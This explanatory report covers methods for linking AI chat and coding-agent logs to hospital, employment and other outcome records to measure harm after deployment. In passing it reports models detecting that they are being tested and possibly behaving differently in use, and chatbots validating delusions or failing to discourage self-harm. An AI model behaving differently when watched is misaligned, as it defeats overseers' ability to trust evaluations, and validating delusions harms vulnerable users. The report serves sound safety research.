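# Linking AI Interaction Logs to Real-World Outcomes to Assess Harm After Deployment

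## What interaction logs record and where they stop

When someone uses an AI system such as ChatGPT, the company that runs it stores an interaction log, which records what the person typed, what the system answered and when. Hospitals, for their own purposes, record admissions, brokers record trades, employers record whom they hire and dismiss, and software projects record the faults their users report. Assessing whether an AI system did harm once people began using it requires both kinds of record, because the log contains the possible cause but not the possible effect. Linking the two is a new practice that borrows many of its methods from drug safety, advertising and medical trials.

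### What a log contains

Consumer chatbots store much more than text. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects a user's name, date of birth and payment details, along with prompts, uploaded files and data from any connected outside services. It also collects the date and time of each request, the IP address, device type, rough location and any feedback the user gives on an answer. A name and date of birth are what one would need to find the same person in hospital records.

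When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless the company has a legal or security reason to keep it or has already de-identified it. Someone investigating a harm discovered a year later may therefore find the conversation gone. The policy does not cover content that businesses send through OpenAI's API, which separate contracts govern.

Outside researchers often work with public logs, which record less. Two such collections are LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a 2023 demonstration site where visitors could choose among models. It includes the text, the model's name and the language, but no times or user identifier (*RAW*, 2026), so researchers can't tell from it whether two conversations came from the same person or which came first. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their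 transcripts (*WildChat*, 2024). WildChat adds times, the exact model version and a hashed IP address, which is a scrambled code that stands for the address without revealing it. However, its users gave no ratings (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026).

The model version matters because companies often replace their models. An investigator who doesn't know which version gave a bad answer can't tell whether the current version still has the fault.

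IP addresses are also an unreliable way to identify people. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where account logins and cookies identify users, and from the largest release of WildChat, where they had to rely on hashed IP addresses. They removed 3,099 WildChat addresses that many people seemed to share, along with the 677,000 conversations from those addresses. The remaining 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each, and presumably some people who seemed to visit only once had returned on a different connection. They also found that WildChat over-represents heavy, skilled users and contains many automated prompts, so a rate of harm calculated from it would not apply to ordinary users.

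The fullest logs come from coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks largely on their own. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each session's log holds the developer's request, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool action (such as opening a file or running a test) with its result, but the model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions. What an organisation can see of its own staff's use also depends on settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export a trace that links each prompt to the model requests and tool actions it set off, but Anthropic leaves tracing off by default and, when it is on, redacts the prompt text and tool content unless the customer asks for them.

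### From an answer to a consequence

An AI's answer usually causes harm only after someone reads it, comes to believe something, and acts on that belief. A chat log contains the full answer, but it contains the belief only if the user writes it down ("ok, I'll wait until Monday"), and it contains the action and its consequence even less often. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review of current practice for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list users' intentions, perceptions and basic characteristics among the things that usage monitoring captures badly. One participant in their workshops said that the stakes change if the users turn out to be children or doctors.

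Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest feels tight, and it replies that he may have strained a muscle and suggests rest. The log contains his description, the answer and the time he received it. It is the same whether he has a heart attack that night or feels better in the morning. If he has a heart attack, the hospital will record the diagnosis and his arrival time, but nobody there will record that he consulted a chatbot first unless a doctor asks.

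The harm from financial advice can be slow to appear as well as missing from the log. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her retirement savings into a single technology fund, and the assistant argues for it. The log ends with her thanks. If she placed an order, her broker has a record of it and the price she paid. A loss might take years to appear. She could also make a large gain by following terrible advice, so a profit in the broker's records wouldn't show that the advice was sound.

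Coding logs cover more because they record the action itself. The agent edits the files, so nobody has to guess whether the developer followed its advice. *SWE-chat* (2026) matches coding sessions to commits, the saved changes in a project's history, and measures how much of the agent's code survives into the final commit, but it doesn't measure what happens after that. If the agent wrote a login check that accepts expired passwords, its survival would show that the developer kept it, but not whether it was sound. The fault could surface months later in a bug report or a break-in, and the people who record it may not know that an agent wrote the code. Richards and colleagues linked sessions to pull requests (proposals to add a change to a project) but did not collect the commits.

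Some harms don't come from any single answer. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a user who mentions depressive thoughts in one session with a user whose messages grow darker over many sessions. Detecting the second pattern requires following the same person for months, which is hard when logs identify users by a hashed address.

### Who holds the missing records

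Several firms may each hold part of the interaction log. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the company that develops a model from the host that runs it on servers and the firm that builds an application on it. For example, Duolingo offers language lessons that run on OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo receives learners' messages and the host also processes them, but users and application firms often expect the host to treat them as private. If a developer publishes its model and people run it on their own machines, there may be no central log. Employers also can't see the work questions that staff ask through personal accounts.

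Outcome records are just as scattered, and the organisations that hold useful data have reasons not to share it. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists privacy rules, contracts, trade secrets and the legal scrutiny that disclosure might bring.

Neither an AI company nor hospitals can work out a rate of harm alone. In a hypothetical country, 100,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain in a year, and hospitals treat 900 heart attack patients who arrived dangerously late. The company's logs don't show who arrived late, and the hospitals' records don't show who had asked a chatbot. With only these two totals, the rate of late arrival among the people who asked could be anything from zero to 90 in 10,000. If someone links the records and finds that 60 of the 900 had asked, the rate is 6 in 10,000.

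### From a count to an effect

An *exposure* is the contact with the AI whose effect is under study. In the chest-pain case, it could be asking about chest pain at all or only receiving a reassuring answer, and the choice determines who counts as exposed. For a lonely person with a companion chatbot, it might be months of use. For a software team, it might be access to a coding tool, whether or not anyone opened it. The *outcome* is what happened afterwards in the world, which in the chest-pain case is a late arrival at hospital.

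*Linkage* means joining a log to an outcome record about the same person, account or piece of code. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a modest example from a study of ChatGPT use. To analyze employment, the researchers used an outside vendor that held the data and allowed only pre-approved queries that returned aggregate results.

The *denominator* is the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. Sixty late arrivals would be alarming among 1,000 people who asked, but much less so among 100,000. Public databases of AI incidents provide counts without a denominator, and participants told Rao and colleagues that those counts depend heavily on news coverage. Adding a denominator can reverse a conclusion. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that total harm from conversational AI is rising but use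 is rising faster, so harm per use is falling. Those estimates use expert judgement to fill gaps in public data, so I would rely only on their direction.

A rate alone doesn't give the *incremental effect*, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the exposure. If 40 of the 100,000 people would have arrived late without the chatbot, it added 20 cases. But it may also have sent some people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and the 60 cases don't include them. If 80 people would have arrived late without it, the chatbot prevented 20 cases, even though 60 still occurred.

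No record contains that 40 or that 80. Analysts have to estimate it, usually from people who did not use the AI, which risks *confounding*, a misleading association produced by a third factor that affects both AI use and the outcome. For example, people who live far from a hospital may be more inclined to ask a chatbot first, and they would arrive late whatever it told them. Comparing them with city dwellers who never asked would make the chatbot look worse than it is. Randomly assigning access addresses this problem where feasible.

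### Why testing before release cannot settle it

Developers already test their models before release, often at length. Rao and colleagues argue that this falls short because tests mostly take place in controlled settings, a model can give different answers to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Better tests could ease all of these problems.

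Better tests of a model would still measure only its outputs. A developer might find that a model mistakes a heart attack for a strained muscle in 2% of trial prompts. That figure doesn't measure how many people with heart attacks will ask the model, how many will believe its answer over a worried spouse, or how many would have stayed at home regardless. Stein and colleagues argue more generally that risks arise from use and depend on how a system interacts with people and society.

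Medicine has long had a similar problem. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) explains that drug studies before approval generally involve no more than 3,000 people and leave out many old people, young people and people with other illnesses. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a study of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of including no case. The parallel with AI is partial. A developer can find rare bad outputs before release by running millions of prompts, but finding rare bad consequences requires following people, and a study of 3,000 users would be just as likely to miss a harm that affects one in 10,000.

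### How the idea took shape

Because trials have limits, drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance. Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics who then led the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, proposed doing the same for algorithms. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?*, Embí recalls using the word "algorithmovigilance" at a research meeting in Portland, Oregon, when someone asked how health systems would deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. Balendran and colleagues date the term to 2021, the year of Embí's commentary in *JAMA Network Open*, but the Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019) had already reported a panel discussion under that name. In slides for a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) defines it as the methods and activities for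 evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. The Regenstrief Institute quotes Embí as saying it is needed because an algorithm's performance changes with new data, new settings and new users.

That proposal came from work on algorithms that support clinical decisions, where the same institution often holds both the software and the patient's record. Balendran and colleagues warn that even there, automatic logs may lack the clinical context needed to make sense of an error. The problem is greater for a consumer chatbot, because another organisation holds the patient's record.

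Stein and colleagues widened the idea beyond medicine in 2024. They called for "interconnected" monitoring that would link information on how firms build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They wanted governments to take the lead, since companies have little incentive to publish such data, and they wanted the findings tied to specific remedies. In their position paper, they give little detail on how to establish the causal links they ask for. One of their suggestions is to compare economic outcomes with AI use by region, but prosperous regions may well adopt AI sooner, which would confound the comparison. Pratt and Tanjaya are more cautious and accept that attributing an impact directly to a particular model may be impossible. That seems right for an outcome such as national employment, but less obviously right for a heart attack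 patient whose chat log and hospital record both exist.

The three categories have since become widely used, including in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Linking them has progressed more slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists turning usage data into meaningful insight about impacts as a key challenge. In health, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes monitoring patients' actual outcomes as a long-term ideal and names data siloed in separate organisations as one obstacle.

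## Defining the harm and measuring it in conversation text

Before linking logs to outcomes, an investigator needs a question that specifies an exposure, an outcome, a comparison and a period. "Does the chatbot harm people with chest pain?" is too vague to answer because it doesn't specify which contact with the chatbot matters, what counts as harm or what the chatbot is being compared with. An answerable question is whether, among adults who described new chest pain to the chatbot in 2026, those advised to rest were more likely to reach hospital dangerously late within a week than those who described similar pain and were advised to go immediately.

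Even that wording would miss a man who dies at home, because he never reaches hospital and so wouldn't count as a late arrival. The outcome would have to include deaths.

### Counting self-harm conversations

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a template for such questions called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. A SORT question has the form "Among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur per year?" The template is modelled on PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), which doctors use to frame clinical questions, but SORT doesn't include a comparison group. It therefore yields a rate, which is enough for its purpose of tracking whether a harm is growing from one period to the next, but it doesn't yield an incremental effect.

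The framework's main example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This measure depends on what the AI wrote, whether or not the user came to harm, so it excludes a death that follows a conversation in which the AI did neither.

Answers to this one question differ by a factor of a million, depending on the source.

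| Source of the count | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| News reports in the OECD's incident monitor, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 4 |
| AI Incident Database, as read by a language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimate from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |

The first row contains individual cases that reached the news. The 2025 figure in the second row comes almost entirely from two entries. One reports OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other describes harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

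The estimate in the third row is based on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It applies that share to US users of all chatbots, then multiplies the result by the proportion of poor responses, which falls from about 60% in 2024 to about 8% in late 2025. Those proportions come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so applying them to ordinary ones probably inflates the total. Nobody knows whether other companies' chatbots fail equally often.

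The top row mostly counts injuries that journalists heard about, while the bottom row counts bad answers, so neither can substitute for the other. Narrowing the question doesn't necessarily help. For example, a search for suicide deaths among teenagers finds few full matches in the databases and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or suicide attempts.

### One answer, one conversation or months of use

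A single answer is the natural exposure when someone acts on one reply, such as advice about a dose of medicine. It has an exact time, so an investigator can check what happened in the following hours. A whole conversation is a better exposure when the risk builds up as the user and the AI respond to each other. Months of using a companion chatbot are harder to study as an exposure because a lot else happens in a person's life in that time.

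*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. The study examined the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to share them. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored ChatGPT's replies in these from 1 to 7, taking into account the likelihood and severity of any harm and whether the reply included safeguards. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and those scoring 3 or lower were classed as high-risk.

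By that rule, between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. Between 52% and 62% of users had at least one high-risk conversation, but this share depends heavily on how often people ask. The 754 donors with any health conversations averaged about 20 each, which gave them many chances to receive at least one bad reply.

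The worst-reply rule has a similar effect within a conversation, since longer conversations have more replies that could fail. This complicates the study's finding that the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest longer conversations as one possible reason. If that is right, some of the rise could come from the scoring rule even if individual replies were no worse.

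The headline rate also depends on the threshold for harm. Between 4% and 6% of conversations received the lowest score of 1, so counting only those as harmful would have cut the rate by about three quarters.

The researchers then gave the judge a profile of the user, drawn from earlier conversations. For the 5,657 conversations with enough history, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because an exercise plan that suits a healthy adult may be dangerous for someone recovering from surgery. Some of the increase could also occur because the judge gives higher risk ratings whenever it is shown a list of illnesses. Doctors' ratings or the users' later health records could distinguish between the two explanations. The study had neither, and Roy Chowdhury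 and Garimella present the scores as measures of risk, not harm.

Even with a profile, the judge still scores one reply at a time. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues from clinical experience that mental health evaluations should assess the whole dialogue. Newer safety tests often stop after five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin cites an OpenAI test of up to 40 turns on suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer. The October version was more stable, a difference that a one-message test would have missed.

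### What logs miss about the people using AI

The user profiles changed the scores because a conversation often doesn't reveal who is asking. The same gap affects research on jobs, where the exposure is using AI for a particular kind of work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, measures this exposure with a survey of US workers and compares the results with published task counts from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's chat logs. The survey had 13,920 employed respondents across four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, ticked the ones they did and then marked those for which they regularly used AI.

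The survey and the logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft showed little agreement. Every pair of these four sources, including the pairs of company logs, had a correlation below 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, reports that the survey's correlation was 0.34 with Anthropic's logs, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's.

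Much of the disagreement seems to come from how classifiers assign a chat to a task. A lawyer who pastes in a contract paragraph and asks for a tighter version would call this drafting a legal document. A classifier without access to the user's occupation will probably label it as editing. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task.

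Some mismatch would remain even if nobody made a mistake, because the survey counts workers and the logs count chats. One person who edits 40 emails a week adds one worker to the survey and 40 chats to the logs. People who take the survey may also not notice AI that is built into other software, and Bick and colleagues treat their figures for AI use as a lower bound.

In studies of harm to employment, these errors affect the measure of exposure to AI. Economists have used chat classifications to estimate which occupations AI affects most, and Bick and colleagues consider those estimates likely to be inaccurate. If they are, a study comparing job losses in "exposed" and "unexposed" occupations would put some occupations in the wrong group. The logs also contain nothing about people who don't use AI, and the survey found no task for which more than 70% of workers used it. People who do the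 same work without AI would make a useful comparison group, but researchers have to find them elsewhere.

### Potential and actualized disempowerment

The most detailed attempt to measure a harm in conversation text is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't truly one's own, or acting against one's values.

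A woman might ask Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. If Claude agrees without question, her picture of the relationship may become less accurate (reality distortion). If it tells her that protecting herself matters more than talking to him, its priorities may displace hers (value judgement distortion). If it drafts an angry message and she sends it unchanged, she may have done something she wouldn't have chosen herself (action distortion).

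The transcript doesn't contain her real values or an independent account of her partner, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They used Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), a tool that uses models to classify conversations and shows researchers only grouped results. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.

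Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion, and validating a questionable belief counts as moderate. The severe level includes both confirming a delusion and giving fabricated information, so its rate combines two different kinds of failure.

Anthropic reports severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. These rates are based on all conversations in the sample, about 40% of which involved software development, where the risk is tiny. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

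The researchers also looked for *actualized* disempowerment, meaning signs in the text that the potential had become real. These signs were statements of a new false belief, actions based on one, or regret over an action the AI had shaped. They appeared for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, for action distortion in 0.018%, and for value-judgement distortion in none. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories and ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to express regret, writing things like "it wasn't me".

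Judging by Anthropic's approximate rates for moderate and severe cases, about one in ten conversations with that level of potential for reality distortion contained a sign that the distortion had occurred, compared with one in fifty for action distortion. This difference doesn't establish that false beliefs are five times as likely to take hold, because a user can express a new belief in the next message but has to send a regretted text message, see the result and return to the same conversation to report it. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations one at a time and regard the actualized rates as probable lower bounds.

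"Actualized" is also a stronger word than the evidence supports. Anthropic describes it as reasonable evidence but not confirmation, since all of it comes from what users typed. It is still a proxy outcome, though a better one than "potential".

### When a harm is rarer than the classifier's mistakes

Rates as low as 1 in 1,300 raise an arithmetical problem that affects any classifier. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and that 1 in 1,300 conversations is truly harmful. In 1.3 million conversations, the results would be:

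| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 6,495 | 1,292,505 | 1,299,000 |
| Total | 7,395 | 1,292,605 | 1,300,000 |

Only 900 of the 7,395 flagged conversations are harmful, or about 12%. The classifier errs on just one harmless conversation in 200, but there are 1,299 harmless conversations for each harmful one. In general, if *p* is the true rate of harm:

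share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

An analyst who counted every flag as a harmful conversation would report a harm rate of 1 in 176, more than seven times too high. False flags would also hide most of an improvement. If a new model version halved the true number of harmful conversations, the number of flags would fall by only 6%, because nearly all the false flags would remain.

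False positives would still be a problem after linking the flagged conversations to outcomes. Suppose a harmful conversation causes 10 extra hospital visits per 100 users, and a harmless one causes none. If only about 12 in 100 flagged users had a harmful conversation, the flagged group would show only about 1.2 extra visits per 100, which a small study could easily miss.

An analyst can, in principle, subtract the expected false flags from the total, but the result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the analyst believed it was 99.45% instead of 99.5%, the corrected rate would be about 1 in 4,700 instead of 1 in 1,300. Measuring specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to label roughly 76,000 harmless conversations by hand. Reading a random sample of flagged conversations and another of unflagged ones takes much less work. The first sample gives the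 share of correct flags directly, and the second helps find missed cases, though it still has to be large if the harm is rare.

Anthropic's classifier must be more specific than the one in this invented example. It flagged 1 conversation in 1,300 as severe, but with 99.5% specificity it would have flagged at least 1 in 200. Its specificity for severe reality distortion must be above 99.9%, which is plausible given the two stages of filtering. Even at 99.95%, about two thirds of the severe flags would be false.

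Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier with human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level whenever people chose none, mild or moderate. The researchers also report that when they tried to find users who treated Claude as a master, the classifier mistakenly included users who ordered Claude to call them master. They warn against treating their figures as precise rates.

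Users had donated their conversations, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could read them. One of the two researchers examined 128 that the judge had rated high-risk and identified a concrete fault in every one, such as a missing referral to a doctor. This suggests that the high-risk ratings were sound, though a review by a clinician who didn't know the judge's ratings would be a stronger check. The review doesn't show how often the judge rated dangerous replies safe.

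### Ratings as a substitute for outcomes

Users' ratings can be a misleading proxy outcome, even though they come from the people affected and are very inexpensive to collect. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

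Ratings fell below average when the text suggested that users had acted on the AI's drafts or adopted its value judgements, but stayed above average when users seemed to have accepted a false belief. Someone who now thinks that relatives are spying on them, and that Claude helped uncover it, has reason to be grateful. Ratings are therefore least reliable when the user hasn't noticed the harm.

The low ratings in the other two groups are weaker evidence than they look. The classifier often identified those conversations by expressions of regret, and people who write that they regret following the AI's advice will naturally rate the conversation badly. The ratings can't show how people felt if they acted on the advice and never came back. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't identify which reply pleased or upset the user.

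Rated conversations are also a poor basis for measuring trends. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers used rated ones to compare late 2024 with late 2025, and found that moderate and severe potential had become more common. They couldn't identify the cause. One possibility is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so users report fewer of them. Troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stayed the same.

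### Similar words, different states of mind

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but Morrin, a clinician, argues that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write nearly the same sentences about being watched, though one is agitated and certain and the other is calm and open to doubt. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some whose thoughts seem detached from reality pose no danger to themselves or anyone else. If Morrin is right, even a classifier that matched human readers perfectly could reproduce their mistakes, because those readers also had only the text.

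Morrin wants researchers to assess users as well as the text of their conversations. After a conversation, researchers could ask how certain the user feels about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strong their urge to continue the conversation is. They could then track the user's sleep that night and later behaviour. For serious harms, Morrin proposes that researchers link transcripts donated by consenting patients to the hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm recorded in their health records.

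The objection is much weaker for the AI's half of the conversation. A log contains everything the AI wrote, so researchers can check whether a reply recommended urgent care without diagnosing the user. Text analysis can measure how often a model gives that advice, at which turn it first does so, and whether a new version does better. It can also reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, such as users having Claude script their romantic messages word for word.

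A classifier can also help prepare a linked study. For the chest-pain question, it could find the people who described similar pain and sort them by the advice they received. Researchers would then need those people's hospital and death records.

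## Joining conversations to records of what happened next

To answer the chest-pain question, researchers need to know which hospital or death record, if any, belongs to each person who asked. They can ask users what happened, invite them to donate their chat histories, or study a chatbot run by a hospital or employer. They can also have a trusted third party match two organisations' files, or use medical records that users have connected to their accounts.

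| Route | Who consents | Who is missing | Which outcomes are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up survey | Each person who answers | People who don't reply, including the dead and the very ill | Whatever people remember and will report |
| Data donation | Each donor, for the chats and for any medical record | People who refuse, can't export their chats or have deleted them | Events in the records that donors agree to link |
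| Chatbot run by a hospital or firm | The organisation, and sometimes each patient or employee | Outsiders, and insiders who use a personal account | Events in the organisation's own records |
| Third-party matching | Both organisations, and users sometimes only through general terms | People whose records don't match | Whatever the partner organisation records |
| Connected accounts | Each user, though for personal help and not for research | People who never connect a record | Events at the providers a user has connected |

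### Asking people what happened

A survey can start from the conversation or from the outcome. An AI company could ask users, a week after they described chest pain, whether they saw a doctor. A hospital could ask its patients whether they consulted a chatbot before coming in. *When Patients Go to "Dr. Google"* (Grasso, Rogalski and colleagues, 2025) took the hospital's approach, surveying 214 of 576 emergency patients about their internet use before the visit. A hospital already has the diagnosis, so it relies on patients' memory only for their chatbot use. However, its sample misses people who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice.

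A survey of users would reach people at home, but those who came to harm may be less likely to reply. For example, suppose 200 of 10,000 users, or 2%, end up in hospital. If 20% of them reply, compared with 40% of the other users, the survey finds 40 hospital visits among 3,960 replies, or about 1%. That is half the true rate, and surveying more people would not correct it if the reply rates stayed the same.

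Researchers can use official records instead of relying on people's memory of the outcome. Researchers working with Denmark's statistics office surveyed 25,000 workers about chatbots in late 2024 and linked their answers to government job records, so the workers didn't have to recall their earnings. But official records also have gaps. A US study that used unemployment benefit claims to detect job losses would miss many of them. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an official estimate that fewer than half of the unemployed filed a claim in some years.

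### Google searches before an emergency visit

The closest precedent for linking chats to medical records used Google searches. From March 2016 to March 2017, research assistants asked patients in the emergency department of a large city hospital at the University of Pennsylvania to download their Google search history and let the researchers link it to their medical record. In return, patients got a 2% chance of winning a $40 gift card. *Google search histories of patients presenting to an emergency department* (Asch, Asch and colleagues) reports how many people remained at each stage.

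| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Approached | 703 |
| Willing to take part in research | 411 |
| Had a Google account | 334 |
| Consented to share searches and medical records | 165 |
| Managed to export their searches | 119 |
| Had any searches in the file | 103 |

The analysis included only 15% of the patients approached. Most of the other 600 declined, either when first asked about research (292) or when asked to share their data (169). Technical problems excluded 62 more. Participants were younger than the department's other patients and more likely to be women. The team also didn't approach anyone under 18 or anyone in the most urgent category. A study of heart attack patients who reach hospital dangerously late would therefore miss some of the patients it needed if it copied this design.

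The 103 patients had made 591,421 different searches, of which 6% concerned health. In the week before the emergency visit, 86 of them made 3,978 searches, of which 15% concerned health. The title of Penn Medicine's *Health-related Google searches doubled in the week before patients’ emergency department visits* refers to this increase in health's share of all searches, not to the number of health searches. The share was higher that week than before for 54 of the 86 patients. Forty-six had searched for something related to the complaint that brought them in, and 13 had looked up directions or other practical details.

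In one set of linked records, a patient had searched "how big is a walnut" and then asked what a fibrous tumour was. The medical record showed that staff at an earlier hospital visit had told the patient about a walnut-sized fibrous tumour. Without that record, the searches would have looked like idle curiosity, but the record itself did not show that the patient had left confused.

The study can't show whether searching made people come to hospital earlier or later, because it includes only people who came. It leaves out anyone who looked up a headache, felt reassured and stayed at home. It helps to include people without the outcome, as in a study of Bing searches by 285 people who reported a stroke and 1,195 in a comparison group, which is described in *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, a review of this kind of research.

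Google's files also leave out searches that people made while logged out, and they contain what a person typed but not the results they saw or clicked on. Researchers therefore can't tell from the files what information a person was exposed to. A patient who searched for "chest tightness" might have read a page urging them to call an ambulance or a page about muscle strain.

Researchers also need to check when each message was sent, because the outcome can change what people type. Asch and colleagues discarded all searches made after a nurse had assessed the patient on arrival. *Using online search activity for earlier detection of gynaecological malignancy* compared women's Google histories with the dates of their GP referrals, and used searches only up to the day before the GP appointment. A chatbot study would need a similar cut-off. Otherwise, a patient who asks ChatGPT in the waiting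 room what "troponin" means would count as someone who consulted it before coming.

### Donated ChatGPT histories

ChatGPT users can export their histories too, and Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 300 of them for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited donors through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The researchers describe the donors as exercising the right to a copy of their own data under EU data protection law. But 149 of the donors lived in the US, and the other 151 lived in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each donor received $5 for their conversations and could earn up to $12 in total by answering a survey and sharing other files.

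The donors shared 138,231 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The exports include ChatGPT's answers, the time of each message and the model used, so they record the exposure far better than a search history does. The donors wrote their messages before joining the study, whereas WildChat's users knew from the start that others would read theirs. Donors' histories covered 714 days on average, which is long enough to follow someone whose messages grow darker over months.

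These donors don't resemble the people most at risk of a heart attack, as only four of the 300 were 65 or older. The entry rules also excluded occasional users, who may have less practice at spotting a bad answer.

Nobody can readily join the chat histories that Karnam and colleagues collected to hospital records, because they chose not to collect the file with each donor's name, phone number and email address. That protects the donors but removes the details a hospital would need to find them. Health was the most common topic, at about 10% of conversations, and 45% of donors said they used ChatGPT for medical advice. The donors' later outcomes are unknown, as are those of the 1,252 people whose histories Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied.

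### Starting from the clinic

Morrin proposes collecting the transcript and the outcome together. A clinician who suspected that a chatbot had contributed to a patient's crisis would file a brief report and invite the patient to donate their transcripts. Ideally, researchers would then link the transcripts to the patient's health records of admissions, use of mental health law (for example, to detain someone for treatment), changes in medication, and self-harm. To limit the privacy risk, they would store names separately from transcripts and analyse the data in a secure environment.

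The dates of the conversations would be especially useful. If a man develops delusions in March, his family may blame the chatbot he talks to every night. His transcripts could show when those conversations began. A start in April, when he was already ill, would rule out the chatbot as the original cause, but a start in January, before anyone noticed symptoms, wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the illness.

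Morrin expects this system to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected cases can't provide these alone, because they leave out everyone who used a chatbot without trouble. Clinicians who have read about "AI psychosis" will probably also suspect it more often. A clinic could get a denominator by inviting every new patient to donate their conversations, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot. It would still need to compare these patients with similar people who hadn't fallen ill to assess whether chatbot use raised the risk.

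Consent would be harder to get than it was in Pennsylvania. A person in acute psychosis may be unable to give it, and someone who believes that others are spying on them is unlikely to hand over two years of private messages. In some of the worst cases the patient has died, and relatives would have to decide whether to donate the messages. Morrin cites the case of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT.

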